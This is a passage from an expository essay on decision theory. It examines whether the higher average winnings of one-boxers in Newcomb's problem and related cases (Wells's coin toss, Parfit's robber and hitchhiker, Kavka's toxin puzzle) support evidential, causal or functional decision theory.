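Gibbard and Harper also point out that if the agent can see into both boxes, people who take only one still end up richer, although both theories recommend taking both. So if ending up richer proves that someone is rational, evidentialists are irrational too. Ahmed's answer relies on a similar difference. He says we should compare only people who face the same choice, with the same options, evidence, probabilities and desires. Someone who sees $1,000,000 faces a different choice from someone who sees an empty box. The one-boxer in Gallow's dialogue gives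 the same answer.

Schwarz, discussing Ahmed's 2014 book, agrees that the people we compare must face the same choice. He imagines giving a dinner at which supporters of CDT order from a five-star menu, while supporters of EDT must choose between rotten rat meat and stale bread. The supporters of CDT eat better, but this is no evidence for CDT.

Both sides accept that a fair comparison needs similar circumstances, but they disagree about whether those circumstances include facts the agent doesn't know. If such facts count, most one-boxers faced a different choice from most two-boxers, because their boxes held different sums. If only the agent's evidence counts, they faced the same choice and one-boxers did better.

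### The chance of a million

In Joyce's version of the causal reply, most two-boxers never had a chance to win the million, because it was never in their box. Greene quotes a version of Newcomb's problem from Joyce's 1999 book in which a psychologist stops the agent on her way to the bank on Monday and offers her $1,000. The previous Friday, he paid $1,000,000 into her account if he predicted that she would refuse. Refusing now can't put money in the account, so if she accepts the $1,000 and finds no deposit, she hasn't missed a chance to be a millionaire.

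In *Frankfurt cases and the Newcomb Problem*, Ahmed (2019) argues that anyone who accepts a common view about free will can't use this defence in every Newcomb problem. He starts from a type of example that Harry Frankfurt introduced. Black wants Jones to vote for Obama rather than McCain, and has secretly put a chip in Jones's brain to detect a pattern that must occur before Jones can decide to vote for McCain. If the chip detects the pattern, Black will make Jones vote for Obama. The pattern never occurs, and Jones votes for Obama without interference. Philosophers who use such examples typically say that Jones had no opportunity to vote for McCain.

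Ahmed changes the story in stages until it becomes a Newcomb problem. Jones now has two buttons, M and O. Pressing O pays $1,000 and pressing M pays nothing, but Black wants everyone who presses M to receive $1,000,000. If the chip detects the pattern that must precede a decision to press M, Black reprograms the machine to pay an extra $1,000,000 whichever button Jones presses. CDT recommends O, which always pays $1,000 more. EDT recommends M if Jones thinks the chip detects the pattern in fewer than 99.9% of cases where people press O. Jones presses O and receives $1,000.

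If Black's readiness to intervene deprived Jones of any opportunity to vote for McCain, it must also have deprived him of any opportunity to press M without getting the million. But nobody was preventing him from pressing M. If he could press M, and couldn't press it without becoming a millionaire, he had an opportunity to become one.

A causal decision theorist can answer the argument by saying that Jones did have an opportunity to vote for McCain. She can also say that he had no opportunity to press M, because the pattern never occurred, though Ahmed disputes this. Even if Ahmed's argument succeeds, it covers only cases in which nobody can press M and get nothing. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, one in a hundred one-boxers finds an empty box, and a two-boxer can still say that she would have been one of them if she had taken one box.

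### When winnings are evidence of a good choice

Adam Bales argued in 2018 that neither side can win this dispute by appealing to success. He imagines people choosing between a button marked "black" and a button marked "blonde". People with black hair get $1,000,000 if they press "black", people with blonde hair get $100 if they press "blonde", and anyone who presses the other button gets nothing. People who press "black" end up much richer on average, but someone with blonde hair would be foolish to press it. Bales concludes that a comparison is fair only if people's circumstances are the same except for their choices and whatever their choices make a difference to.

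Causal and evidential decision theorists will disagree about what "make a difference" means in this seemingly neutral condition. If it means "cause", the agent's choice makes no difference to what is in the opaque box. We would then have to compare people whose opaque boxes have the same contents, and the argument for one-boxing fails. If it means "provide evidence about", the contents may differ and the argument succeeds. Choosing between these meanings amounts to choosing between CDT and EDT, so Bales thinks the argument ends in deadlock.

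In 2016 Caspar Hare and Brian Hedden tried to avoid the deadlock with a different problem. An agent may take one of three crates, A, B or C, and an infallible predictor has already decided what to put in each. B pays more than A if he predicted A, and the same otherwise, so a causal decision theorist won't take A. Once she is sure she won't take A, she can rule out that he predicted it. C then pays more than B if he predicted B, and the same if he predicted C, so she takes C. People who take A receive $1,000,000, while people who take C find that all three crates are empty.

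A two-boxer can at least say that she is $1,000 richer than she would have been if she had one-boxed. Someone who takes C can't say anything similar, so Hare and Hedden conclude that this case is not a stalemate. Bales replies that the person who takes C couldn't have done better either, because A and B were empty too. To show that C was a mistake, we still have to compare her with people who had full crates. This answers the argument as stated, but CDT still recommends C for an advantage that C never delivers.

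Gallow tries to explain what we can learn from people's riches if CDT is right. The two-boxer in the dialogue proposes that a choice earns the difference between what it brings and what the alternative would have brought. On this measure, two-boxing earns $1,000 and one-boxing loses $1,000. The one-boxer's million is like an inheritance, which makes an heir rich without showing that he invests well.

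The one-boxer objects that her choice raised her fortune by $1,000,000. But if the predictor had paid the million into her bank account the day before, as in Joyce's version, taking one box would have added nothing. The timing of the payment shouldn't affect which choice is rational. The two-boxer's measure gives the same result in both versions, because either way the one-boxer has $1,000 less than she could have had.

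This measure has a cost, which another game in the dialogue brings out. Envelope Y always holds $20. Envelope X holds $100 if the predictor expected the agent to take Y, and is otherwise empty. The predictor is right 90% of the time:

| | Average received | Average the other envelope would have paid | Average loss from not taking the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who take X | $10 | $20 | $10 |
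| People who take Y | $20 | $90 | $70 |

Both choices waste money, but taking X wastes less, so the two-boxer concludes that she should take X. She accepts that people who take Y leave with twice as much, but says that creating wealth, rather than merely having it, is a sign of rationality.

The one-boxer admits that leaving the $1,000 behind didn't cause the million to be in the box. But it was evidence that the million was there, and she thinks this is enough for her to take credit for the million. Gallow's proposal therefore gives causal decision theorists a consistent account of success, but one that evidentialists have no reason to accept.

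### Arntzenius's baseball bets

Frank Arntzenius proposed a case in 2008 in which he thought evidentialists would end up poorer. The Yankees win 90% of their games against the Red Sox, and before each game the agent must bet on one team:

| | Yankees win (0.9) | Red Sox win (0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on the Yankees | wins $1 | loses $2 |
| Bet on the Red Sox | loses $1 | wins $2 |

Someone who always bets on the Yankees gains 70 cents a game on average, and someone who always bets on the Red Sox loses 70 cents. But before the agent bets, an infallible predictor tells her whether she will win or lose her bet. If she will win, a bet on the Red Sox pays $2 and a bet on the Yankees pays $1. If she will lose, she loses $1 on the Red Sox or $2 on the Yankees. EDT therefore recommends the Red Sox every time. Arntzenius thought that CDT would recommend the Yankees every time, because being told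 "you will win" or "you will lose" is not by itself evidence about the game.

Ahmed and Price object that the example is subtly incoherent, and that Arntzenius calculates the average over the wrong set of bets. As Wells explains, we should compare people who have the same information. Those who bet on the Red Sox receive more among people who know they will win, and lose less among people who know they will lose. Before the predictor speaks, an evidentialist expects bets on the Yankees to do better, but at that point EDT also recommends the Yankees. She never makes a bet that she expects to do worse than the alternative.

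The claim about CDT is also doubtful. If a causal decision theorist learns that she will lose her bet, leaning towards one team gives her a reason to bet on the other, just as leaning towards one city in Death in Damascus gives a reason to go to the other. Arntzenius's calculation avoids this instability only by assuming that she has no beliefs about which bet she will make. Wells adds that if people could pay a small fee not to hear the predictor for the whole series, followers of both theories would pay it and bet on the Yankees, so neither group would end up richer than the other.

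### Wells's coin toss

Wells therefore designed a case in which a fair coin determines what everyone finds in a box: a cheque for $6,000 if it lands heads, or a bill for $4,000 if it lands tails. The agent must take the box, but can choose to take it for free or pay $3,000. Paying sounds absurd, and people who pay lose $2,000 on average, while people who take the box for free gain $1,000.

After the coin toss, a predictor foresees whether the agent will pay for the box, and sets a light:

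- If the box contains the cheque and she foresaw the agent taking it for free, she turns the light on.
- If it contains the bill and she foresaw the agent paying, she turns the light off.
- In the other two cases, she tosses another coin to decide.

The agent sees the light before she chooses, unless she pays a fee of $2,000 to choose without seeing it.

To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that the predictor is never wrong. Wells shows that the theories give the same advice if she is right 99% of the time. If the light is on and the agent pays for the box, it must contain the cheque, because the predictor would otherwise have turned the light off. The agent gains $6,000 − $3,000 = $3,000. If the light is on and she takes the box for free, the chance of a cheque is only 2/3, because the light always comes on with a cheque and comes on half the time with a bill. Her expected gain is 2/3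 × $6,000 − 1/3 × $4,000, or about $2,667. We can work out the results for an unlit light in the same way:

| | Light on | Light off | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay $3,000 for the box | $3,000 (1/4 of rounds) | −$3,667 (3/4 of rounds) | −$2,000 |
| Take it for free | $2,667 (3/4 of rounds) | −$4,000 (1/4 of rounds) | $1,000 |

EDT recommends paying for the box whether the light is on or off. An evidential decision theorist who foresees this expects to lose $2,000 if she looks at the light. She therefore pays the $2,000 fee, takes the box for free without looking, and loses $1,000 on average. A causal decision theorist looks at the light and takes the box for free either way, since this leaves her $3,000 better off than paying for it, whatever the box contains, and she gains $1,000 on average.

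Wells concludes that causal decision theorists do better here because CDT gives better advice. In the earlier case, where an agent pays not to learn what is in Newcomb's box, evidentialists still end up richer because the predictor favours people who will take one box. In this case, the agent has no influence on what is in the box. Evidentialists can't blame their losses on being unable to bind themselves to take the box for free after seeing the light, because causal decision theorists can't bind themselves either and still do better.

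In the table, people who pay for the box do better both when the light is on and when it is off, yet they do worse overall. This is because they see the light on in only a quarter of rounds, while people who take the box for free see it on in three quarters. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox. The baseball bets show a similar reversal. Bets on the Red Sox do better for people who know they will win and for people who know they will lose, but worse over the whole series.

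In *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb's Problem and Elsewhere*, Ahmed (2020) denies that Wells has found a decision problem in which evidentialists have the same opportunities as causal decision theorists and do worse. He identifies four decision problems that Wells's example could describe and argues that evidentialists do at least as well in each. He also presents a case in which causal decision theorists have equal opportunities and end up poorer. As Weatherson explains the reply, the two kinds of agent aren't in the same position when they decide whether to look at the light, because one expects to use EDT afterwards and the other expects to use CDT. They therefore have different evidence about what looking will lead to.

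Weatherson doubts that evidentialists can consistently give this reply. In Newcomb's problem, a causal decision theorist who knows how she will choose expects the opaque box to be empty, while an evidential decision theorist expects it to be full. If a difference in expectations makes the comparison unfair, the original argument for one-boxing also relies on an unfair comparison.

An evidentialist could answer that the two cases aren't alike. In Newcomb's problem, both agents agree on how likely the box is to be full if they take one box and if they take both. In the coin-toss case, they disagree about what will happen if they look at the light. The difference is real, but it excuses the evidentialist only if such conditional probabilities are the right basis for choice, which causal decision theorists deny.

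### Winnings that depend on another choice

Weatherson offers a different game to avoid the dispute about later choices. A player sees how a fair coin has landed and says "up" or "down". A demon who can't see the coin, but has correctly foreseen what she would say in each case, then guesses how it landed. Her payoffs are:

| Coin | She says | Demon guesses heads | Demon guesses tails |
|---|---|---|---|
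| Heads | up | 40 | 400 |
| Heads | down | 0 | 0 |
| Tails | up | 40 | 28 |
| Tails | down | 0 | 44 |

Everyone should say "up" on heads. A player who says "down" on tails reveals how the coin landed, so the demon guesses correctly and she gets 44. If she says "up" on both, the demon learns nothing from her answer and guesses at random, so she gets 34 on average when the coin lands tails. EDT therefore recommends "down" on tails. Its followers get 40 on heads and 44 on tails, an average of 42.

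Under Gallow's theory, the player should say "up" on tails, because "up" is worth 12 more than "down" if the demon expected "up", while "down" is worth only 4 more than "up" if he expected "down". The demon then always guesses at random, and the player's average is (40 + 400 + 40 + 28)/4 = 127.

Followers of the two theories disagree only when the coin lands tails, and they have the same evidence when it does. But which group ends up richer depends on the payoff of 400, which a player can receive only on heads. If that payoff were less than 60, followers of EDT would have the higher average, though neither theory's advice would change. Weatherson concludes that arguments from average winnings prove too much, because for almost any two theories, followers of one do better in some problems and worse in others. The game isn't meant to show that Gallow's theory is correct, since its followers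 still end up poorer in Newcomb's problem.

An evidentialist can point out that when the coin lands tails, people who say "down" get 44 and people who say "up" get only 34 on average. She gave similar answers about the baseball bets and the coin toss. In each case she compares only people who face the same choice with the same evidence. But EDT recommends the option with the highest average in this comparison. So if their probabilities are accurate, EDT's followers will do best by this standard in every problem, and their success can't be independent evidence for the theory.

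The argument establishes that one-boxing is an excellent sign of wealth, and that an agent about to take both boxes should expect to be poorer than an agent about to take only one. A causal decision theorist can agree and still think that taking one box leaves the agent $1,000 poorer than taking both would. Someone who hasn't chosen between the theories might consider the averages and find that she wants to act as the rich people do. That would be another judgement about the case, and she might judge differently after reading about Joyce's bank deposit.

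## Judging a disposition or a theory instead of an act

Evidentialists argue from average winnings by comparing people who act differently. Greene instead compares people who use different decision theories, and EDT then loses its advantage in some problems. For example, if both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent, EDT and CDT each recommend taking both boxes, so with a reliable predictor their followers usually find only the $1,000. People whose theory recommends taking only one box, even when they can see the million in it, usually find the million there.

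Greene wants a theory whose followers do well in both versions, which he calls a "success-first" theory. Many ordinary one-boxers seem to want this too. When Schwarz taught Newcomb's problem to undergraduates, few of the one-boxers were evidentialists, and many agreed after some discussion that their reasoning also favoured taking only one box when the boxes are transparent.

The economist Thomas Schelling had already put success before principle in 1960. In his example, two people in separate rooms each say "heads" or "tails" and win a prize if they match. Standard game theory gives no reason to prefer either word, so it recommends picking at random, which wins half the time. Most people say "heads" and win much more often. Schelling concluded that the best rule people can find is rational, whatever its rationale. The example doesn't favour judging theories over judging acts, because anyone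 who expects her partner to say "heads" also maximises expected utility by saying it.

### What the experimenter varies

Earlier we met two of Greene's experiments on Newcomb's problem, which vary either the act or the agent's decision theory. Another of his experiments fits EDT, and all of them apply to transparent boxes too:

| What varies | What the experimenter holds fixed | Opaque box | Both boxes transparent |
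|---|---|---|---|
| The act | Whatever the act can't affect | take both | take both |
| The act | Whatever the act is no evidence about | take one | take both |
| The agent's theory | Whatever her theory can't affect | take one | take one |

The first row is CDT's advice and the second is EDT's. An experiment that varies the theory measures causes and effects just as CDT's experiment does, because the theory an agent uses helps to cause the prediction. Greene therefore thinks that a one-boxer can accept everything causal decision theorists believe about causation, and that the real disagreement is about what to vary.

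Greene varies the theory because false beliefs, lack of ability and bad luck already stop people getting what they want, and he thinks it would be odd if being rational were a further hindrance. He also rejects the reply that Newcomb's predictor rewards irrationality. She rewards people she expects to take one box, whatever their reasons, and would pay a confused causal decision theorist who was going to take one by mistake. He thinks two-boxers should admit that rational agents end up poorer in this problem.

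### Conditions for a fair trial

The rational act depends on the agent's beliefs, which may not match the facts that determine her winnings. Nozick's original description mentioned only the agent's confidence in the predictor, and if that confidence is misplaced, one-boxers may not end up rich. Greene solves this by imagining a situation in which the agent's beliefs are true. If she thinks the predictor is right 99% of the time, we imagine one who is, and work out how followers of each theory would do on average. Anyone who says that one-boxers are richer is already assuming that the predictor is as reliable as the agent believes.

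The first of his three conditions is accurate beliefs. The second is unlimited reasoning, so that nobody does badly for lack of time to calculate. The third is that payoffs must not depend on which theory someone holds, apart from the choices it leads to. If a demon killed everyone who used CDT, their deaths would not be evidence against CDT, just as the deaths of flu patients would not be evidence against a drug if someone poisoned everyone who took it. Newcomb's problem meets this condition because the predictor responds to the choice she foresees, not to the theory behind it.

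We can relax the second condition and ask which theory works best for people with limited time or ability. That question makes sense only for theories, because an act has the same results however someone arrived at it. A theory that takes hours to apply may do worse than a cruder one.

The smoking lesion, in which a lesion causes both smoking and cancer, is an easy case for Greene. The agent believes that neither her choice nor her decision theory affects whether she has the lesion, so in the imagined trial the same percentage of people have it whichever theory they follow. A theory that forbids smoking therefore reduces pleasure without preventing any cancer. This argument doesn't rely on the tickle defence or on intuition. It also covers Neal's version, where the lesion influences which decision rule people use, because the rule still doesn't affect who has the lesion.

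Greene's test does less to separate the theories in Death in Damascus. If Death almost never errs, nearly everyone dies whatever theory they follow, so the best theory is the one that sends people to the more pleasant city. But suppose the man can pay $1 to have a coin toss choose the city, and Death can't predict the toss. Half of those who pay survive, so the test favours a theory that recommends paying. It is less clear that CDT recommends it, since riding to Aleppo after a coin toss seems to have the same effects as riding there without one, apart from the lost dollar.

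Greene suspects that no theory does best in every trial that meets his conditions. He claims only that the rational act in a given problem is the one recommended by a theory that does best in that problem.

### Plans, resolutions and strategies

Gauthier had proposed something similar in 1986, to show that it is rational to keep agreements. Suppose two neighbours agree to help paint each other's houses on successive weekends. Each loses 1 by helping and gains 3 by being helped. Once her own house is painted, the second neighbour would do better to stay at home. But if the first neighbour can tell that she is the sort of person who would stay at home, he won't help her in the first place. So people who keep such agreements gain 2, while people who would break them gain nothing. As MacIntosh (2022) explains, Gauthier thinks the aim of rational choice is to make one's life go as well as possible,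 but he denies that a rational person must deliberate by looking for the act that best serves this aim.

Gauthier called the sort of agent he recommended a constrained maximiser. In Greene's restatement of the proposal, an agent should perform an act if, at some earlier time, following a plan that included the act maximised expected utility. This leaves open when to assess the plan. In Newcomb's problem, the best plan is to take one box if assessed before the prediction, but to take both if assessed afterwards. The proposal therefore gives no definite advice until someone chooses a time, and if that time is after the prediction, its followers end up as poor as followers of CDT.

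Edward McClennen's "resolute chooser" (1990) carries out a plan if it was the best one at the time she resolved to follow it. If she hears about the predictor on Monday, resolves to take one box, and has her brain scanned on Tuesday, she takes one box on Wednesday and probably finds the million. But in the usual version of the problem, she first hears about the prediction when she is standing in front of the boxes. She has made no resolution, so she takes both and probably gets $1,000. Judged by results, the theory has a weakness, because it works only for people who hear about the prediction before it is made.

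Meacham's "cohesive" decision theory needs no warning. It assesses comprehensive strategies, each of which assigns an act to every decision problem an agent could face. The value of a strategy CS is

CoEU(CS) = Σ ic(w : CS) × iu(w)

Here w ranges over possible worlds, ic is the agent's initial degrees of belief and iu is her initial utilities. Meacham prefers to define her initial beliefs as those she ought to have if she had no evidence. We can read "w : CS" evidentially, as the probability of w given that she follows the strategy, or causally, as the probability w would have if she were to follow it. She finds the best strategy and does what it prescribes for the problem in front of her. In effect, she does what she would have bound herself to do at the beginning, even if she never thought about it then.

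Meacham's rule can require an agent to act on beliefs she no longer holds, which may seem strange. He replies that what she has learned still affects what she should do, because a strategy can prescribe different acts for different states of belief. If the objection is that she should maximise expected utility by her current beliefs, it assumes the standard theory. He thinks the rule is justified so far as it gives intuitively correct advice, but admits that some of its advice is odd. Under the rule, for example, an alcoholic who expects to start drinking if she goes to a bar should go anyway, because the best strategy is to go and not drink.

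Greene objects that neither reading of the formula gives the results he wants. On the evidential reading, the agent shouldn't smoke in the lesion case, unless some form of the tickle defence works. On the causal reading, her choice in Newcomb's problem depends on whether the prediction has already happened, and someone with no evidence doesn't know what time it is. Suppose an infallible predictor fills the boxes at noon on 1 July 2017. A one-boxing strategy gains her $999,000 if her initial standpoint is before then and costs her $1,000 if it is after, so it is the better strategy only if she thinks the chance that the prediction is still to come is greater than one in a thousand. It is hard to see how anyone could assign that probability without evidence, or why the right number of boxes should depend on it.

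### The armed robber

These proposals differ about timing, but they all infer that an act is rational from the merits of the disposition, plan or strategy behind it. *Reasons and Persons* (Parfit 1984) gives the best-known reason to doubt this inference. In Parfit's example, an armed robber orders a man to open his safe and threatens to shoot the man's children one by one if he doesn't. If the man gives him the gold, the robber may kill the whole family so that nobody can identify his car. If the man refuses, the robber will probably shoot a child to show that he is serious.

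The man has a drug that makes people extremely irrational for a short time. He drinks it and tells the robber to go ahead and kill the children, because he loves them. Threats and torture are useless against someone in this state, so the robber's best option is to leave before the police arrive.

On any plausible theory, it was rational for the man to take the drug. It would even be irrational for him to take an antidote while the drug's effects last. But what he does under its influence is still irrational. Parfit calls this "rational irrationality" and concludes that a theory can consistently imply that people should make themselves act in ways that are irrational by its own standards.

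His less extreme case is Kate, a writer whose strongest desire is that her books be good, and who works so hard that she is often exhausted and depressed. She believes it is irrational to do what is worse for oneself, so she thinks she acts irrationally when she overworks. But without that desire her work would bore her, and her life would be worse. She can say that her acts are irrational although she isn't, because it would be irrational to get rid of the desire that produces them. A causal decision theorist can say the same of someone who took the one-boxing treatment.

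Gauthier replied that the drugged man's behaviour is useful because it convinces the robber, and so is rational on any view. Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, changes the story to meet this reply. The robber sees the man take the drug and already knows what it does, so nothing the man does afterwards makes any difference. The man then burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. He does this because of a disposition that is good for him to have, so Gauthier's view implies that burning them is rational, which is hard to believe. Gauthier also said that "rationality" is a technical term in this debate, but he wanted to show that our ordinary ideas about rationality are sometimes mistaken, and he can't show that by giving the word a new meaning.

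### When a disposition stops paying

In another of Parfit's examples, two people share a desert island, and neither can hide what he is disposed to do. One of them always carries out his threats and has a bomb that could destroy the island. He makes the other his slave by threatening to set it off. The slave's best hope is to become someone who always ignores threats, because threatening him would then be pointless.

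Suppose freedom is worth 100 to the slave, slavery 1 and death 0, and there is a 5% chance that his master will forget about the change and threaten him anyway. Becoming a threat-ignorer then has an expected value of 95, compared with 1 for remaining a slave. He makes the change, but his master forgets about it and threatens to blow them both up unless the slave hands over a coconut. In Parfit's later version, a rescue party has just landed, so handing over the coconut would be worth 100 and refusing would be worth 0.

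At first Gauthier accepted that it would be rational to refuse and die. He later revised his view, and Parfit suggests a further revision he could have made. The versions differ on when a disposition has to be beneficial for acting on it to be rational. We can add what each would imply for an agent who made herself a one-boxer before the prediction:

| The agent must have reason to think that | Refuse the coconut? | Keep a promise she could secretly break? | Take one box? |
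|---|---|---|---|
| acquiring the disposition would benefit her (judged when she acquired it) | yes | yes | yes |
| acquiring it has made her life better on the whole (judged now) | yes, if it once saved her life | yes | yes |
| having it is making her life better now | no | no | no |

The last version avoids the absurd death, but it also gives up the promise-keeping that Gauthier set out to defend. Being trustworthy helps someone while she is negotiating an agreement, but once the other side has done its part, she may do better to lose the disposition just long enough to break her word. A one-boxing disposition likewise has no further benefit once the predictor has filled the boxes.

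According to Greene, Gauthier proposed a new rule in *Assure and Threaten* (1994), that an agent should carry out a plan only if doing so leaves her better off than if she had never committed herself to it. A one-boxer passes this test, since without the commitment she would probably have only $1,000. The islander doesn't have to refuse the coconut, because he would be better off as a living slave than dead. The new rule treats the two cases differently, as most people would, but it does worse by the standard of success. Someone who follows it won't carry out a threat that has failed, so nobody who understands her will believe her threats.

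### The step from disposition to act

Gauthier also argued directly for the inference that Parfit rejects. He claimed that anyone who accepts a policy can't consistently reject the acts it requires. In his view, if it is rational to adopt a policy of nuclear retaliation because it deters attack, it must be rational to retaliate if deterrence fails. Lewis agreed about the policy but denied that retaliating would be rational.

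Parfit defends Lewis by pointing out that the intention to retaliate is what deters an attack. Retaliation itself contributes nothing to the policy's success, and a disposition may be worth having even if some of the acts it leads to are bad. In Newcomb's problem, a person gets the million because of the disposition that the predictor detects. If the predictor is very reliable, a person can hardly have that disposition without eventually leaving $1,000 behind. This shows that the loss is worth accepting as part of a package, as is the drugged man's behaviour.

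Gauthier also argued that people who accept his view of rationality do better than people who accept the standard one. Parfit answers with an objection from the philosopher Shelly Kagan. The two theories conflict, so if the standard theory is true, Gauthier's is false. If the standard theory is false, it doesn't matter that it implies people should believe Gauthier's. Gauthier accepted that a demon might reward people for false beliefs about rationality, but the reward wouldn't make those beliefs true.

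Yudkowsky and Soares complain that CDT tells its followers to stop using it. Parfit calls a theory that tells people to believe some other theory "self-effacing", and he denies that this is a defect, since we have no reason to assume that the best theory of rationality recommends itself. A success-first theorist will reply that decision theories are tools, and that it makes no sense to keep one that recommends its own replacement. The two replies assume different views of what a decision theory is for.

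### The toxin puzzle

*The Toxin Puzzle* (Kavka, 1983) separates the reward from the act more sharply than Newcomb's problem does. A billionaire offers someone $1,000,000 if, at midnight tonight, she intends to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make her painfully ill for a day but have no lasting effects. A reliable brain scanner will check her intention, and if she has it, the money will be in her account by ten in the morning. She doesn't have to drink the toxin to keep the money. She would gladly be ill for a day to become a millionaire.

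She can foresee that by tomorrow afternoon she will already know whether she has the money, and that drinking will then only make her ill. If she expects to change her mind, she doesn't intend to drink. The contract rules out ways of getting round this, such as hiring a hypnotist or promising to give her fortune to a party she hates if she doesn't drink. Repeating "I will drink it" won't help either. Kavka concludes that people can't form intentions at will, any more than they can believe whatever they would be rewarded for believing. Intentions depend on reasons for acting, and the money gives her a reason to intend to drink but no reason to drink.

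Some philosophers think she can form the intention because drinking is rational after all. On their view, intending to drink is rational, and this makes drinking rational too. If she accepted this, she would expect to drink, and so could sincerely intend to. Levy, in *On the Rationalist Solution to Gregory Kavka's Toxin Puzzle*, rejects two arguments for this view, one based on promises to oneself and one from Gauthier.

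Greene's kind of test favours drinking, because followers of a theory that recommends it get $1,000,000 and a day of illness, while followers of a theory that forbids it get nothing. But this comparison doesn't give someone who already has the money a reason to drink in the afternoon. Although she has the money only because she is someone who drinks, that doesn't show what she would gain by drinking now.

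The toxin puzzle also shows why deciding to do something is different from binding oneself to do it. Schwarz says that someone who binds herself to take one box turns her future self into an automaton, which carries out the plan without making a decision. The toxin contract rules out such binding, so the agent must decide later whether to drink.

### How far the objection reaches

The armed robber case is a weaker objection to Greene than to Gauthier, because Greene assesses theories rather than dispositions in general. Suppose the robber can tell which theory the man follows. A theory that recommends ignoring threats and otherwise behaving sensibly would protect the children and also save the manuscripts, so it does better on Greene's test than any theory that recommends burning them. If the robber would be convinced only by the man taking the drug, the best theory recommends taking it,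 and the man isn't following any theory while he is under its influence.

The island case is harder for Greene. The master responds to what the islander would do, so the case meets the condition that no one gets a reward just for holding a theory. The islander's beliefs are accurate, since the mistake was his master's. If threat-ignoring theories do best on average, as they do with the numbers above, Greene seems committed to saying that it is rational to refuse the coconut and die with rescuers on the beach. An exception for threats made by mistake might not help, because it would give the master a reason to fake absent-mindedness. Anyone who finds the refusal irrational therefore has to reject the step from the best theory to the rational act, whatever they think about Newcomb's problem.

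Greene himself also limits the view by starting his experiment when an agent can adopt a decision theory. If the predictor studied her parents and filled the boxes before she was born, no theory she adopts can have caused the prediction. One-boxers would still be richer than two-boxers, but Greene says this comparison would measure the merits of whatever produced the agents, not how rationally they decide. By the reasoning he applies to the smoking lesion, a theory that recommends taking both boxes would leave its user $1,000 better off in this case. So it seems an agent should take one box if the predictor scanned her last week and both if the predictor worked from her parents' genes, even if the two methods are equally reliable.

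A person can also adopt a new decision theory after the prediction. If the experiment started at that point, it would favour taking both boxes, and Greene would face the question about timing that he raised for Gauthier. He wants the experiment to capture all the effects of using a theory, so he presumably means it to start at the earliest point at which the agent could have adopted one. A two-boxer can answer that the agent isn't choosing at that earliest point.

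Meacham had already used a case in which the prediction is made before the agent is born to show that even a causal decision theorist who can bind herself gets only $1,000. Any view that judges a theory only by what it causes has this limit. FDT avoids it by dropping the requirement that the agent's procedure cause the prediction.

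## Functional decision theory's claim to perform better

FDT requires only that the prediction depend on the same function as the agent's choice. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate this with a prisoner's dilemma between psychological twins, who sit in separate rooms and know that they reason exactly alike. If both cooperate, each gets $1,000,000, and if both defect, each gets $1,000. If only one defects, she gets $1,001,000 and her twin gets nothing. Neither twin's choice affects the other's, so under CDT both defect and get $1,000. Under FDT, each asks what would happen if their shared reasoning led to "cooperate", so both cooperate and get $1,000,000.

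EDT also recommends cooperating here, as it recommends one-boxing in Newcomb's problem. But in its simple form it recommends against smoking in the lesion case. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that followers of FDT get the best results in all these problems, and that in some others they do better than followers of either CDT or EDT.

Gibbard and Harper argued that nobody could consistently take one box in Newcomb's problem and smoke in the smoking lesion problem. In both problems, something the agent can't affect settles whether she gets the large prize, and she then decides whether to accept a small sure gain. Yudkowsky and Soares reply with two offers to a causal decision theorist. One would bind her to take one box, before the prediction is made, and the other would bind her not to smoke, before any cancer develops. She would accept the first and reject the second, so they conclude that the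 problems must differ in some way that matters. That seems right, but CDT can explain the difference, because only the first commitment, like the one-boxing treatment described earlier, would cause a better result.

### Fair problems

A predictor could make any theory look good. Suppose "alphabetical decision theory" tells people to choose whichever option comes first in the alphabet, and a predictor pays $1,000,000 to everyone who follows it. Causal decision theorists say Newcomb's problem is similar. Yudkowsky and Soares, like Greene, answer that the predictor in Newcomb's problem responds only to the choice she foresees, regardless of the theory behind it.

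They call a problem fair if the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on her behaviour in that problem. Behaviour here includes what she would do in situations that may never arise, but not how she reaches her decisions. They say they know of no fair problem in which FDT does systematically worse than a rival.

The definition of a fair problem is informal, and Yudkowsky and Soares point out a difficulty with it. Suppose someone punishes anybody who acts as a copy of one particular follower of FDT would. The punishment depends only on acts, but that follower is always punished, while a causal decision theorist might escape. Yudkowsky and Soares would rather compare this follower with a causal decision theorist whose opponent punishes people for acting like a copy of *him*. But they have no general method for turning a problem that is unfair to one theory into a matching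 problem that is unfair to another.

### Three problems with predictors

In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, the agent can see inside both boxes, and the predictor puts $1 million in the second box only if she expects the agent to leave the $1,000 on seeing both boxes full. CDT and EDT recommend taking both boxes, but FDT recommends leaving the $1,000.

Parfit's hitchhiker is dying in the desert. A driver offers to take her to the city if she will pay $1,000 from a cash machine when they arrive. The driver can't enforce the deal, but he can tell with 99% accuracy whether she is lying. Being left in the desert would be as bad for her as losing $1,000,000. FDT recommends paying once she is in the city. CDT and EDT recommend refusing, because by then paying only makes her poorer. If she can foresee that she will refuse, she can't honestly promise to pay, and the driver will probably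 leave her behind.

We can calculate the average results, assuming that the predictor is also right 99% of the time and that anyone who finds the second box empty takes the $1,000:

| | Foreseen correctly (0.99) | Foreseen wrongly (0.01) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes one box on seeing the million | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | $990,010 |
| Takes both boxes on seeing the million | $1,000 | $1,001,000 | $11,000 |
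| Pays the driver in the city | −$1,000 | −$1,000,000 | −$10,990 |
| Refuses to pay in the city | −$1,000,000 | $0 | −$990,000 |

If we add $1,001,000 to each of the hitchhiker's payoffs, we get the payoffs for the transparent boxes. Yet many people would pay the driver and take both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that the framing misleads people, who picture money left in a box in one case and death in a desert in the other, and that they feel indebted to a driver who has saved their life. If the hitchhiker cares only about her own payoffs, though, it's hard to justify treating the two cases differently.

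*Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) describes a simulation of 3,000 agents, half following CDT and half following FDT. It points out that FDT does better with transparent boxes than with opaque ones. If the predictor wrongly leaves the box empty, a follower of FDT can see this and take the $1,000, whereas with opaque boxes she would take the empty box and get nothing. With our numbers, the gain is only $10 on average.

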